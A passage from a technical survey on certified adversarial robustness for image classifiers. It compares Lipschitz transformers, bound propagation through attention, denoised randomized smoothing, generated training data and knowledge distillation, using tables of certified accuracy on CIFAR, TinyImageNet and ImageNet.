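| TinyImageNet, 12 layers | 2×10²⁸ | 13.2 | 36.3% | 13.1% | 2.3% |
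| ImageNet, ViT-T/16 | 2×10²⁷ | 10.9 | 57.9% | 32.4% | 21.7% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-T | 5×10²⁷ | 13.6 | 67.2% | 31.6% | 17.3% |
| ImageNet, ViT-S/16 | 1×10²⁸ | 72.9 | 69.2% | 51.3% | 0% |

ViT-T/16's bound fell from 10²⁷ to about 11, a large reduction for a loss of less than 5 points in clean accuracy. But certifying this radius requires a margin of 0.2 times the bound, which is 2.2 for ViT-T/16 and 14.6 for ViT-S/16. No image had a large enough margin in any of the twelve ImageNet models above the smallest size, including ViT-S/16, which has about 20 million parameters. Some of these models still had bounds above a billion.

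With the same procedure, small convolutional networks did much better, certifying 57.3% on CIFAR-10, 25.4% on CIFAR-100 and 26.3% on TinyImageNet. The transformer figures need some caution because the paper's main text gives no bound for layer normalization, which the pretrained models contain. If the calculation omits layer normalization, the bounds do not cover the whole network.

Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, leave the pretrained encoder unchanged and certify a simple classifier on top of it. The classifier models each class's encoder outputs as a Gaussian, chooses the best-fitting class, and has a closed-form certificate. For two equally common classes centred at 0 and 4 with variance 1, an output at 1 has a certified radius of 1, equal to its distance from the decision boundary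 at 2.

Dividing this radius by a local bound on how much the encoder stretches distances gives a certified radius for changes in the image. With a bound of 20, a radius of 1 becomes 0.05. The paper reports state-of-the-art or competitive certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For a transformer encoder, though, a deterministic guarantee still requires a proved local bound for attention, which the classifier does not provide.

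### Attention compared with fixed mixing

Hu, Zou and colleagues compared LiResNet with transformer designs of the same depth and width on the two CIFAR datasets. One design used OLSA, a form of attention with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Another used a spatial MLP, which mixes positions with learned weights that are the same for every image. They also tried replacing the transformer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, with their linear residual block.

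*LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) replaced attention with a shift of some channels, as LipNeXt later did, and used the EMMA loss from LiResNet for training. The next table gives certified accuracy at 36/255 without generated data.

| Network | How it mixes positions | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT | distance-based attention | 33.1% | 9.1% | 2.3% |
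| OLSA transformer | 1-Lipschitz attention | 56.6% | 28.4% | – |
| Spatial MLP | fixed weights | 62.6% | 33.7% | – |
| Spatial MLP, linear residual block | fixed weights | 63.3% | 36.5% | – |
| LipShiFT | shifts | 63.2% | 34.1% | 28.1% |
| LiResNet | convolutions | 66.9% | 38.3% | 30.6% |

(The LiResNet figures for CIFAR are slightly higher than those in the earlier depth experiment, although the paper gives the same configuration for both.)

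OLSA is best compared with the spatial MLP that has an ordinary feed-forward block, because only the mixing differs. The spatial MLP, which mixes with fixed weights, certified 6.0 points more on CIFAR-10 and 5.3 more on CIFAR-100. The linear residual block added another 0.7 and 2.8 points. Hu, Zou and colleagues concluded that attention is a bigger obstacle than the skip connections, and that none of the Lipschitz alternatives they tried was competitive with LiResNet.

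These experiments used only 50,000 training images, and transformers usually need more data than convolutional networks to do well. Training 1-Lipschitz attention from scratch on ImageNet would be a fairer test, but nobody seems to have published one.

LipShiFT's certified accuracy may be slightly too high. Menon and colleagues multiply the Lipschitz bound by 1 − p at test time, where p is the dropout rate, the share of values that training randomly sets to zero. This is valid only if the network multiplies its activations by the same factor at test time. Common software instead scales up the remaining values during training and leaves the test-time network unscaled, in which case the bound should not be multiplied by 1 − p. If LipShiFT uses dropout this way, every certified radius is 11% too large when p = 0.1.

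Brau and colleagues write in their October 2026 tutorial that they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilizing training than to certification. The published accuracies support this view, at least for networks that keep attention.

### Passing bounds through attention

Interval bounds do not need a global Lipschitz constant, because they cover only the inputs near one image. The dot products and softmax in attention still loosen these bounds.

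Interval arithmetic treats the two factors of a product as independent. If x lies between −1 and 1, it bounds x·x between −1 and 1, although the true range is 0 to 1. Every attention score is a sum of such products. Suppose queries and keys have 64 entries of size 1, each uncertain by ±0.1. Each product then has a half-width of 0.2. The 64 half-widths add up to 12.8, and dividing by √64 gives the score a half-width of 1.6.

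The softmax makes this worse. With 196 tokens whose scores all lie between −1.6 and 1.6, each weight is at most 0.11, and these upper limits add up to 22, although the true weights always add up to 1. If every value is exactly 1, the output must also be 1, but multiplying each weight's upper limit by its value and adding the products gives an upper limit of 22.

Linear bounds can preserve some of the lost dependence. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) bounds each product with planes above and below it, and bounds the exponentials and division in the softmax similarly. It verifies sentiment classifiers with up to three layers against changes to one or two word vectors.

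*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) also splits the inputs of products into smaller ranges. For x·x with x between -1 and 1, splitting at zero gives the exact range of 0 to 1 in both halves. The verifier handles small vision transformers, but each split creates more cases, and attention contains many products.

Certified training of vision transformers has barely begun. VNN-COMP 2023, a competition for verification programs, included a three-layer vision transformer for CIFAR-10. Its developers added a small interval-bound loss to adversarial training and replaced layer normalization with batch normalization. None of the ℓ∞ results on TinyImageNet or downscaled ImageNet described earlier comes from a transformer.

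### Smoothing a pretrained transformer

Randomized smoothing avoids these calculations because its guarantee holds for any classifier, however steep it is. The classifier only has to recognize images covered in Gaussian noise, which an ordinary pretrained transformer does badly. Denoised smoothing puts a denoiser in front of the transformer and treats the two networks as one classifier.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images of the form √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise, where a depends on the noise level. To match this form, they multiplied the noisy image by √a, choosing a so that (1 − a)/a = σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the smoothing noise. For example, σ = 0.5 on pixel values from 0 to 1 becomes σ = 1 on the scale from −1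 to 1 that these models usually take, so a = 0.5 and the multiplier is 0.71. The diffusion model then estimates the clean image in one step, and the transformer classifies it.

Without retraining either network, they reached 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. This is well above LipNeXt's result at the much smaller radius of 36/255 (0.14). The comparison is not entirely fair, because pretrained transformers may have learned from many more images than ImageNet contains.

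Every noisy copy has to pass through both the denoiser and the classifier. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about 134 days on one GPU at the speed Lei and colleagues measured for a diffusion denoiser. Their own vision transformer, rRCM-B, needs no denoiser and is nearly 40 times as fast.

Certifying a small radius takes fewer noisy copies of each image. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, 2026) smoothed a ResNet with 2,000 copies per image and certified 56.08% of ImageNet at radius 0.14. They also propose a test that takes less computation, intended partly for vision transformers. It uses unlabelled images to calibrate a rule for accepting predictions. The test needs 51 passes per image, 50 of them to choose the label, but accepts only 56.11% of predictions, right or wrong, while smoothing accepts 70.06%.

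The faster test limits only the average rate at which an attacker can change a prediction and still have it accepted. Zargarbashi and colleagues set that limit at 5% of future images in their experiment. They can also run full smoothing on the images that the test rejects, which raises acceptance to 72.35% but takes 829 passes on average.

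## Adding generated training data

Adding generated images to the training data has raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 by 2 to 11 points on the CIFAR datasets and by about 3 points on ImageNet. The images come from a diffusion model, usually trained on the same data as the classifier. The one published attempt with interval bounds failed, but probably because of its radius schedule.

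### The procedure

In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) developed the method for adversarial training. They trained a generative model and an ordinary classifier on the original training set, generated a large pool of images and labelled them with the classifier. They then trained the robust network on a mixture of real and generated images. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the method raised the best empirical robustness without outside data from 57.14% to 66.10%.

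To train certified networks, Hu, Leino and colleagues use diffusion models that generate an image for a requested class, so each image comes with a label. Some images do not match their labels, so the researchers score each image by the probability that an ordinary classifier assigns to the requested class and discard the lowest-scoring 20%.

In *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of generated data on certified networks. They did not filter the images. Each epoch uses 30% real and 70% generated images but still contains 50,000 in total, so it takes no longer than an epoch of only real images. Over 600 epochs, the network trains on 21 million generated images, counting repeats, so each image in a pool of 1 million appears about 21 times. Each real image appears about 180 times, instead of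 the 600 times it would without generated data.

### Why images without new information can help

Generated images can reduce overfitting even when the generator is trained on the classifier's own 50,000 images and adds no outside information about the classes beyond the assumptions built into its design. A classifier can get a large margin on a training photograph by fitting details specific to it, and that margin may not carry over to new photographs. Generated images vary those details, so the classifier has to keep its margins over a wider range of inputs.

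Even very crude generated images can improve robustness. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the 5,000 training images of each CIFAR-10 class and drew a million samples. The samples were extremely blurry, but adding them to adversarial training, in a mix with 80% real images, raised empirical robustness by 0.93 points.

Their theory suggests that a network with unlimited capacity needs only accurate labels, a generator that sometimes produces realistic images, and no generated images that fool the labelling classifier. A network with limited capacity also needs the generated images to follow the same distribution as the real ones. Lipschitz networks have limited capacity, and better generators help them. When Hu, Leino and colleagues switched to a newer diffusion model, certified accuracy rose by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 points on CIFAR-100, before filtering.

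However, they explain the benefit differently. In their view, Lipschitz networks underfit and waste capacity on outliers and images close to a decision boundary. Generated images are easier to classify on average, so adding them lets the network use more of its capacity on typical cases. As evidence, they report that training accuracy rises faster on generated images.

Experiments by Altstidl and colleagues help separate the two explanations. They varied the pool from 50,000 to 10 million images but kept the share of generated images at 70%. Certified accuracy generally rose until the pool reached about 1 million, while the gap between training and test accuracy shrank. If easier images were the whole explanation, a small pool should have worked as well as a large one, so reduced overfitting must be at least part of it.

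When Hu and colleagues trained larger versions of LipNeXt on the CIFAR datasets without generated images, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy eventually fell, which is further evidence of overfitting.

### Four architectures and three pool sizes

Altstidl and colleagues tested ℓ∞-distance nets and SortNet for ℓ∞ changes, and LiResNet and a network of LOT layers for ℓ2 changes. The table gives certified accuracy at a radius of 8/255 for the ℓ∞ networks and 36/255 for the ℓ2 networks.

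| Dataset and network | No generated images | 1 million | 5 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-distance net | 34.00% | 37.53% | 37.20% | 37.03% |
| CIFAR-10, SortNet without dropout | 36.50% | 41.76% | 41.52% | 41.78% |
| CIFAR-10, LOT | 64.39% | 68.93% | 69.05% | 69.03% |
| CIFAR-10, LiResNet | 65.21% | 68.05% | 68.12% | 68.11% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞-distance net | 9.36% | 10.45% | 10.25% | 10.47% |
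| CIFAR-100, SortNet without dropout | 9.20% | 17.28% | 16.69% | 17.25% |
| CIFAR-100, LOT | 32.92% | 36.50% | 36.56% | 36.22% |
| CIFAR-100, LiResNet | 36.41% | 38.54% | 38.66% | 38.90% |

SortNet's gains from generated data look larger than they are because the comparison network lacks dropout, which reduces overfitting. With dropout and no generated data, SortNet certified 39.72% of CIFAR-10 images. Generated data improves on that result by 2.1 points, compared with 5.3 points over the network without dropout. The near-doubling on CIFAR-100 may also be overstated, since the paper gives no result with dropout for that dataset.

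When generated data was added to LOT's training set on CIFAR-10, 698 of the 10,000 test images became both correct and certified, while 246 lost that status. The network trained only on real images had already classified 573 of the 698 correctly, but with margins too small to certify.

Increasing the pool of generated images from 1 million to 10 million made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy changed by an average of 0.03 points across all 27 combinations of network, size and training length, while changing the random seed alone can change it by 0.5 points or more. Some of the shorter runs could not have used the larger pool fully, because 200 epochs include only 7 million generated images, but accuracy also levelled off in the longer runs.

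Adversarial training keeps benefiting from extra images for longer. In earlier experiments, going from 1 million to 100 million generated images added about 2.5 points of empirical robustness. Altstidl and colleagues suggest that the Lipschitz limit itself narrows the gap between training and test loss, so fewer images are enough to close it. They conclude that once extra images stop helping, only better algorithms and larger networks can raise certified accuracy further.

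### Predicting the gain

The generalization gap, here clean accuracy on training images minus clean accuracy on test images, is a useful predictor of the gain from generated data. For SortNet trained for 3,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, removing dropout widened the gap from 4.16 to 12.89 points, and the best gain rose from 1.60 to 4.27 points, or about 0.3 points for each extra point of gap.

The study's 2023 preprint, *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, compared the gains with the gap before adding generated images, which can be measured in advance. The final paper compares the gains with the reduction in the gap, which requires training both networks. The two measures should be similar when the generated images close most of the gap.

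The relationship between the gap and the gain from generated data had a similar slope for every architecture except ℓ∞-distance nets, but the starting level differed between architectures. Predicting the gain from a 10-point gap in a new design therefore requires at least one run with generated data to find the starting level. After that, the gap can help predict which settings will benefit most.

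### Gains in the largest Lipschitz networks

The next table gives certified accuracy at 36/255, without and then with generated images. Lai and colleagues measured the first two rows, and Hu and colleagues measured the others.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Recipe* architecture | 69.8% / 78.1% | 40.2% / 48.4% | 35.3% / 38.4% |
| BRONet | 70.6% / 78.3% | 40.2% / 49.1% | 37.6% / 40.7% |
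| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 73.2% / 79.2% | 44.1% / 51.2% | – |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | – / 81.7% | – / 55.2% | – |

Hu, Leino and colleagues found even larger gains with their own generated images, from 69.2% to 78.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 39.0% to 50.1% on CIFAR-100. The benefit can be greater at larger radii. At 108/255 on CIFAR-10, BRONet's certified accuracy rose by 12 points to 54.5%, above the 49.0% AOL reached without generated data.

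Generated images also made a larger LipNeXt worthwhile. With them, doubling the network to 512 million parameters added 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.0 on CIFAR-100.

On ImageNet, both networks gained 3.1 points from 2 million generated images. That is only 1.6 generated images for every real one, whereas Lai and colleagues used 80 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100. Nobody seems to have varied the number of generated images on ImageNet, so the gain may not have levelled off yet. ImageNet's larger set of real images may also leave less overfitting for generated images to reduce. The billion-parameter LipNeXt networks trained without generated images, so it is unknown whether they would gain from them.

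### Where outside data enters

Some of these results depend on data beyond the named training set. Hu, Leino and colleagues trained their CIFAR and TinyImageNet generators only on the corresponding datasets, but they filtered the generated images with a classifier pretrained on 940 million other images. The filtering therefore passes some outside information to the certified network.

Filtering seems to have a small effect. With equal numbers of real and generated images, it added 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100. They attribute the larger effect on CIFAR-100 to its greater number of classes, which leads to more mislabelled images. They did not measure the filter's effect in their final mixture, which has three generated images for every real one.

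Other networks were also trained on images that had passed this filter. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on the same released images, and Lai and colleagues took their CIFAR images from filtered collections released by that group and another. Their certificates are just as valid, but the results do not show how much a network can learn from 50,000 CIFAR images alone. The experiments by Altstidl and colleagues with unfiltered images are better evidence for that.

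On ImageNet, Lai and colleagues used EDM2, a diffusion model that generates compressed images at this resolution. A decoder from Stable Diffusion, trained on images outside ImageNet, converts the compressed images into pixels. Outside data may therefore also have contributed slightly to BRONet's 40.7%.

### A failed test with interval bounds

Altstidl and colleagues also tried MTL-IBP, the loss that mixes attacks with interval bounds, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Certified accuracy fell from 35.08% to zero as they added generated images, and they concluded that the method cannot benefit from them.

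Clean accuracy, however, rose from 53.69% to almost 95%, which is typical of a network trained with hardly any robustness requirement. The radius schedule could explain this. De Palma raises the radius over 80 epochs at this setting. Adding 200,000 generated images to the original 50,000 makes the dataset five times as large. If the program counted the 80 epochs by that larger size while each actual epoch still contained 50,000 images, the ramp-up would take 400 epochs, and a 260-epoch run would end 65% of the way through it.

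The table compares this calculation with the published results.

| Epochs | Generated images | Share of ramp-up completed, if stretched | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | none | 100% | 53.69% | 35.08% |
| 260 | 100,000 | 100% | 57.70% | 32.04% |
| 260 | 200,000 | 65% | 66.04% | 21.07% |
| 260 | 500,000 | 30% | 79.31% | 0.34% |
| 520 | none | 100% | 54.68% | 35.95% |
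| 520 | 200,000 | 100% | 57.34% | 33.05% |
| 520 | 500,000 | 59% | 68.63% | 17.57% |
| 520 | 1 million | 31% | 79.10% | 0.54% |

Certified accuracy collapses only in the four runs where the stretched ramp-up would not finish, and runs that complete similar shares of the ramp-up have similar results. Verification of those four runs stopped after 24 hours, so their figures cover only some test images. The paper does not discuss this possibility, and confirming it would require checking the code or repeating the runs with a fixed schedule.

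Even so, networks trained with interval bounds will probably gain less from generated images. A network that cannot certify many of its training images is mainly underfitting, and more images of the same kind will not fix that. In the 520-epoch runs, adding 50,000 generated images lowered certified accuracy from 35.95% to 34.74%, although even a stretched ramp-up would have finished after 160 epochs. At small radii, expressive losses put little weight on the bounds and restrict the network less, so overfitting is more likely. A gain is therefore more likely on TinyImageNet at 1/255, which has only 500 real images per class.

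### Choosing the pool and the training settings

Generated data is most worth trying when a network does much better on training images than on test images. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, 1 million generated images are a sensible starting point. The best share of generated images in training seems to be 70% to 75%. Hu, Leino and colleagues reached 76.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with equal numbers of real and generated images, 78.1% with three generated images per real one, and 75.4% with generated images alone. Filtering the generated images is more useful when there are many classes, and a filter trained only on the original dataset avoids using outside data.

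Training settings should also change when generated images are added. Without these images, training LOT for 600 epochs instead of 200 lowered its certified accuracy from 64.53% to 64.39%. With them, the longer training raised the best result from 67.58% to 69.05%. Longer training gave the most consistent improvement in the experiments by Altstidl and colleagues. Each epoch takes the same time, so getting the full benefit can triple the training time.

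Larger networks also benefited more from generated images. At the longest training length, going from the smallest LiResNet to the largest added 1.1 points without generated images and 1.5 with them. Dropout had helped SortNet on real images alone, but it became slightly harmful once generated images reduced the overfitting. LOT gained up to 1.1 points when the learning rate was lowered gradually along a cosine curve instead of in a few large steps.

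## Distilling from a teacher network

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Researchers first used it to compress large networks into smaller ones, but in certified training the two networks usually have the same architecture, and the teacher is trained on attacks. At an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, distillation has raised certified accuracy by about 1.2 points on TinyImageNet and 0.6 points on downscaled ImageNet, and clean accuracy by more than 2 points on both.

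The teacher can be useful even if a verifier can certify few or none of its predictions. Brau and colleagues point out that robustness and certifiability are logically independent, and distillation doesn't need a proof about the teacher. The teacher only supplies target numbers for each training image, while a bound-based loss keeps the student certifiable. The student can therefore benefit from an image representation that the teacher learned without the restrictions interval bounds place on the weights.

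### Matching features

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, compares the two networks' features, meaning the outputs of the last hidden layer. The teacher's output on the clean image gives a target value t for each feature. The student's features should stay close to these targets under every allowed change to the image, so the ideal penalty would be the largest squared distance between the student's features and the targets within the radius.

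That maximum is too hard to compute exactly, but the distance at an attacked image gives a lower bound, and IBP gives an upper bound. If a feature's interval runs from l to u, the point furthest from t is one of the two ends, so the feature's squared distance is at most the larger of (l − t)² and (u − t)². Adding the larger value for each feature gives the upper bound.

CC-Dist moves between the two limits by shrinking each interval [l, u] towards a, the feature's value on the attacked image. The new interval runs from (1 − α)a + αl to (1 − α)a + αu. If the target is 0.5, the attacked value is 0.7 and the original interval runs from 0.2 to 1.4, the penalty is 0.04 at α = 0, 0.30 at α = 0.5 and 0.81 at α = 1.

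CC-Dist's main loss is CC-IBP, which mixes attacked and worst-case scores. CC-Dist uses the same α in this loss and in the penalty. Because the last layer is linear, passing the shrunken intervals through it gives exactly the mixed margins that CC-IBP uses. The total loss is the CC-IBP loss plus five times the average penalty per feature.

At small radii, the exact form of the penalty seems to matter little. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, single runs reached 64.60% certified accuracy with the full penalty, 64.22% with the attacked features alone and 64.50% with the student's clean features. Using only the IBP limit gave 63.93% and required a weight 10,000 times smaller. Training without a teacher gave 63.50%.

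### Gains from CC-Dist

Each cell below gives clean accuracy, empirical robustness and certified accuracy, in that order. The first two columns of results are averages over six runs. The teachers' certified accuracy is based on only the first 500 test images, so it could be misleading.

| Dataset and radius | CC-IBP, no teacher | CC-Dist | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% / 69.03% / 63.51% | 81.59% / 70.62% / 64.43% | 88.23% / 73.26% / 1.2% |
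| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% / 36.06% / 34.89% | 55.18% / 36.40% / 35.05% | 78.16% / 41.62% / 0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% / 30.00% / 26.45% | 43.86% / 32.30% / 27.61% | 47.18% / 34.17% / 17.4% |
| Downscaled ImageNet, 1/255 | 26.41% / 16.75% / 13.56% | 28.62% / 18.35% / 14.12% | 40.30% / 25.34% / 0% |

At 1/255 and 2/255, clean and certified accuracy both rose by more than run-to-run variation would explain. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by a point but certified accuracy barely changed. De Palma attributes this to how different the teacher and student are at the larger radius. Distillation closed a larger share of the clean-accuracy gap between the teacher and the undistilled network where that gap was smaller, which fits this explanation fairly well. It closed 43% of a 6-point gap on TinyImageNet, 16% of a 14-point gap on downscaled ImageNet, and 4% of a 24-point gap on CIFAR-10 at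 8/255.

Much of the added robustness is not certified. On TinyImageNet, empirical robustness rose by 2.3 points and certified accuracy by 1.2. On downscaled ImageNet, the gains were 1.6 and 0.6 points. The students also take longer to verify, with the estimated time rising from 1.9 to 3.2 days on TinyImageNet and from 9 to 14 days on downscaled ImageNet.

Other attack-based losses benefit from a teacher too. On TinyImageNet, De Palma added matching penalties to SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R. Clean accuracy rose by 2.7 to 3.1 points and certified accuracy by 0.9 to 1.1 points, but only MTL-IBP's certified gain was clearly larger than the variation between runs.

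The weight on the teacher's features has much the same effect as the trade-off parameter in an expressive loss. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, raising it steadily increased clean accuracy and empirical robustness, while certified accuracy peaked at an intermediate weight and then fell.

Training the teacher accounts for most of the extra training time. On TinyImageNet, the teacher took 9.6 hours and the student 15.1, compared with 14.6 hours for CC-IBP alone. On downscaled ImageNet, the teacher took 30 hours and the student 90. The teacher took less time than the student on both datasets, although the earlier count of training rounds suggested that the two would need similar amounts of computation.

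### Matching probabilities

AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, compares the networks' output probabilities instead of their features. Its loss is

(1 − α) × KL(teacher on the clean image ‖ student on the attacked image) + α × IBP loss.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when they are equal. The first term replaces the usual attack loss but isn't a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT isn't strictly an expressive loss.

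The teacher's probabilities are called soft labels, whereas a hard label gives the correct class a probability of 1. Suppose the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.2. The divergence is smallest when the student's score for "cat" exceeds its score for "dog" by log(0.6/0.2) = 1.10. If the student gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 on the attacked image, a training step lowers its score for "cat", because the gradient for each class's score is the student's probability minus the teacher's. With a hard label, the gradient would be 0.7 − 1, so the step would raise the score. A hard-label loss keeps falling as the correct class's score rises further above the others, and never reaches its minimum.

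Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the loss smoother and therefore easier to combine with IBP. A finite target may also help because very large margins tend to require large weights, which widen the intervals. Melis and colleagues did not compare AD-CERT with label smoothing, which mixes the hard label with equal probabilities for all classes and so sets a finite target without a teacher. So it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the finite target and how much from what the teacher has learned.

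In the main comparison by Melis and colleagues, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 35.84% at 8/255 and 28.19% on TinyImageNet, with clean accuracies of 79.21%, 53.69% and 40.06%. The certified accuracies are 0.4 to 0.7 points higher than those of MTL-IBP in *CTBENCH*, whose code Melis and colleagues built on. Kaulen and colleagues reached 30.67% on TinyImageNet without a teacher, using a longer search than anyone seems to have run for a distilled network. Melis and colleagues did not test AD-CERT on downscaled ImageNet.

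De Palma had also tried matching class scores, but on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 this reached 63.65%, barely above the 63.50% without a teacher. That version compared the teacher's scores with scores that already included the interval bounds, and it also kept the hard-label loss. AD-CERT leaves the bounds out of the comparison with the teacher, which may explain why matching probabilities works better there.

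### Conflicting results for CC-Dist

Melis and colleagues also trained CC-Dist in their own code, with the same teacher, settings and verifier as they used for AD-CERT. The cells again show clean accuracy, empirical robustness and certified accuracy.

| Dataset and radius | CC-Dist, De Palma | CC-Dist, Melis and colleagues | AD-CERT, same set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.59% / 70.62% / 64.43% | 81.04% / 69.97% / 59.80% | 79.21% / 68.38% / 65.20% |
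| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.18% / 36.40% / 35.05% | 54.32% / 35.69% / 34.55% | 53.49% / 36.46% / 35.60% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43.86% / 32.30% / 27.61% | 43.79% / 32.66% / 23.57% | 41.38% / 30.68% / 27.68% |

In the shared set-up, CC-Dist has higher clean accuracy on every benchmark but lower certified accuracy, by 4.1 points on TinyImageNet and 5.4 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Melis and colleagues suggest that using interval bounds in the distillation term regularizes the network too strongly. This explanation does not fit well with CC-Dist's higher clean accuracy, since stronger regularization from interval bounds usually lowers clean accuracy.

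The two versions of CC-Dist have almost the same clean accuracy and empirical robustness on TinyImageNet, so they differ mainly in how much of their robustness a verifier could prove. Several differences in the set-up could be responsible:

- De Palma trained teachers with different ℓ1 penalties and chose the one that produced the best student. Melis and colleagues mostly used ready-made teachers from *CTBENCH*.
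- They gave CC-Dist the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT. The mixing weight α and the ℓ1 penalty match De Palma's, but on TinyImageNet they searched for attacks up to twice the certified radius. They also averaged the weights over the course of training.
- De Palma allowed branch-and-bound 600 seconds per image, and Melis and colleagues allowed a different program 400 seconds.

The choice of teacher may explain much of the disagreement at 8/255. When Melis and colleagues switched to a teacher trained on De Palma's short schedule, CC-Dist reached 34.81%, close to De Palma's average of 35.05%. They did not repeat this at the smaller radii, where the disagreement is much larger. Running De Palma's verifier on their networks would show whether the missing certificates come from training or verification.

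In their own papers, AD-CERT reaches 28.19% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet and CC-Dist reaches 27.61%, but CC-Dist has 3.8 points more clean accuracy. AD-CERT's lead depends on tuning, because its certified accuracy was 27.68% with the earlier settings in the table. CC-Dist looks like the better compromise if De Palma's set-up can be reproduced, whereas AD-CERT is the safer choice with a ready-made teacher.

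### Choosing the teacher

Training a student to match a robust teacher's output probabilities on clean images does not make the student robust. Melis and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 without any bound-based loss. At 2/255, the teacher had 72.41% empirical robustness, but the student had only 30.72%. At 8/255, the figures were 42.48% and 0.52%. The students had higher clean accuracy than their teachers, so they had learned the task, but matching the teacher on the training images does not limit how fast the student's scores change around those images. When the student was trained to match the same probabilities on attacked images, its empirical robustness was 73.62% at 2/255 and 41.64% at 8/255.

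Another remedy, from *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021), is to add a penalty on the difference between the student's and teacher's gradients with respect to the image. Two networks with equal outputs and gradients at a point also agree nearby, as long as both are linear there. The paper proves that the student is at least as robust as the teacher under ideal conditions, which include the student matching the teacher perfectly. *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (2023) gives certified methods for checking whether a student is as confident as its teacher around an image, with experiments on datasets up to CIFAR-10.

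Clean features were enough in CC-Dist because the CC-IBP loss already made the student robust, but the teacher still had to be robust. With an ordinarily trained teacher on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma's student reached 81.48% clean accuracy, almost the same as with a robust teacher. However, its certified accuracy fell from 64.60% to 62.52%, a point below the result with no teacher. This drop also makes it unlikely that distillation helps certification merely as general regularization. An ordinary teacher's features probably include details that a small perturbation can overwrite, and a student that copies them becomes harder to certify.

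An ordinary teacher did less harm in AD-CERT, where it lowered certified accuracy at 8/255 from 35.85% to 35.37%. This is still above the 34.80% that Melis and colleagues measured for CC-IBP without a teacher. The IBP term has half the weight at this radius, so the student may depend less on its teacher. Each of these comparisons uses single runs at one radius.

A better adversarially trained teacher does not reliably produce a better student. Melis and colleagues tried four such teachers at 8/255, with empirical robustness from 35.93% to 42.55%. The AD-CERT students' certified accuracy ranged only from 35.21% to 35.84%, and the best student came from the teacher with the lowest clean accuracy.

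The evidence on larger teachers comes from one preliminary experiment on TinyImageNet. De Palma replaced the CNN-7 teacher with the residual network PreActResNet18 and kept CNN-7 as the student.

| Teacher | Teacher's clean accuracy | Teacher's accuracy under PGD | Student's clean accuracy | Student's certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 47.18% | 36.07% | 44.08% | 27.40% |
| PreActResNet18 | 50.90% | 39.98% | 43.03% | 26.09% |

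The residual teacher was better on both measures but produced a worse student. The residual teacher had trained for 30 epochs and the CNN-7 teacher for 100, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size, and De Palma still hopes that suitably trained larger teachers will help. It may also be easier to train a plain seven-layer network to reproduce the features of a similar network. When both teacher and student were PreActResNet18, distillation raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from 52.88% to 53.63%, measured with a verifier that used only linear bounds.

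### Smoothed and Lipschitz students

Randomized smoothing needs a network that classifies noisy images well, so distillation can train the student to match the teacher on noisy copies of images. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, do this mainly to save training time. They minimize the distance between the teacher's and student's probabilities on images with Gaussian noise, without using the true labels. On CIFAR-10, a ResNeXt student trained in 4.8 hours, while training the same network with SmoothMix, a method for training smoothed classifiers, took 45.2 hours. The student's average certified radius, which counts misclassified images as zero, was 0.558, compared with 0.516 for SmoothMix.

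On ImageNet, distilling from a small teacher limited the certified robustness of a larger student. A ResNet18 teacher and its ResNet50 student both had an average certified radius of 0.684, while a ResNet50 trained directly reached 0.820. The pattern was the same with two other methods of training the teacher, so this kind of distillation saves time but doesn't make full use of the larger network's capacity.

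Certificates from interval bounds do not carry over to smoothing. When Vaishnavi and colleagues smoothed a ResNeXt trained with CROWN-IBP, its average certified radius was only 0.064, and that of its student was 0.065. They explain that deterministic training limits the teacher because it requires a correct answer for every input within the radius, whereas smoothing only requires a correct answer to be likely.

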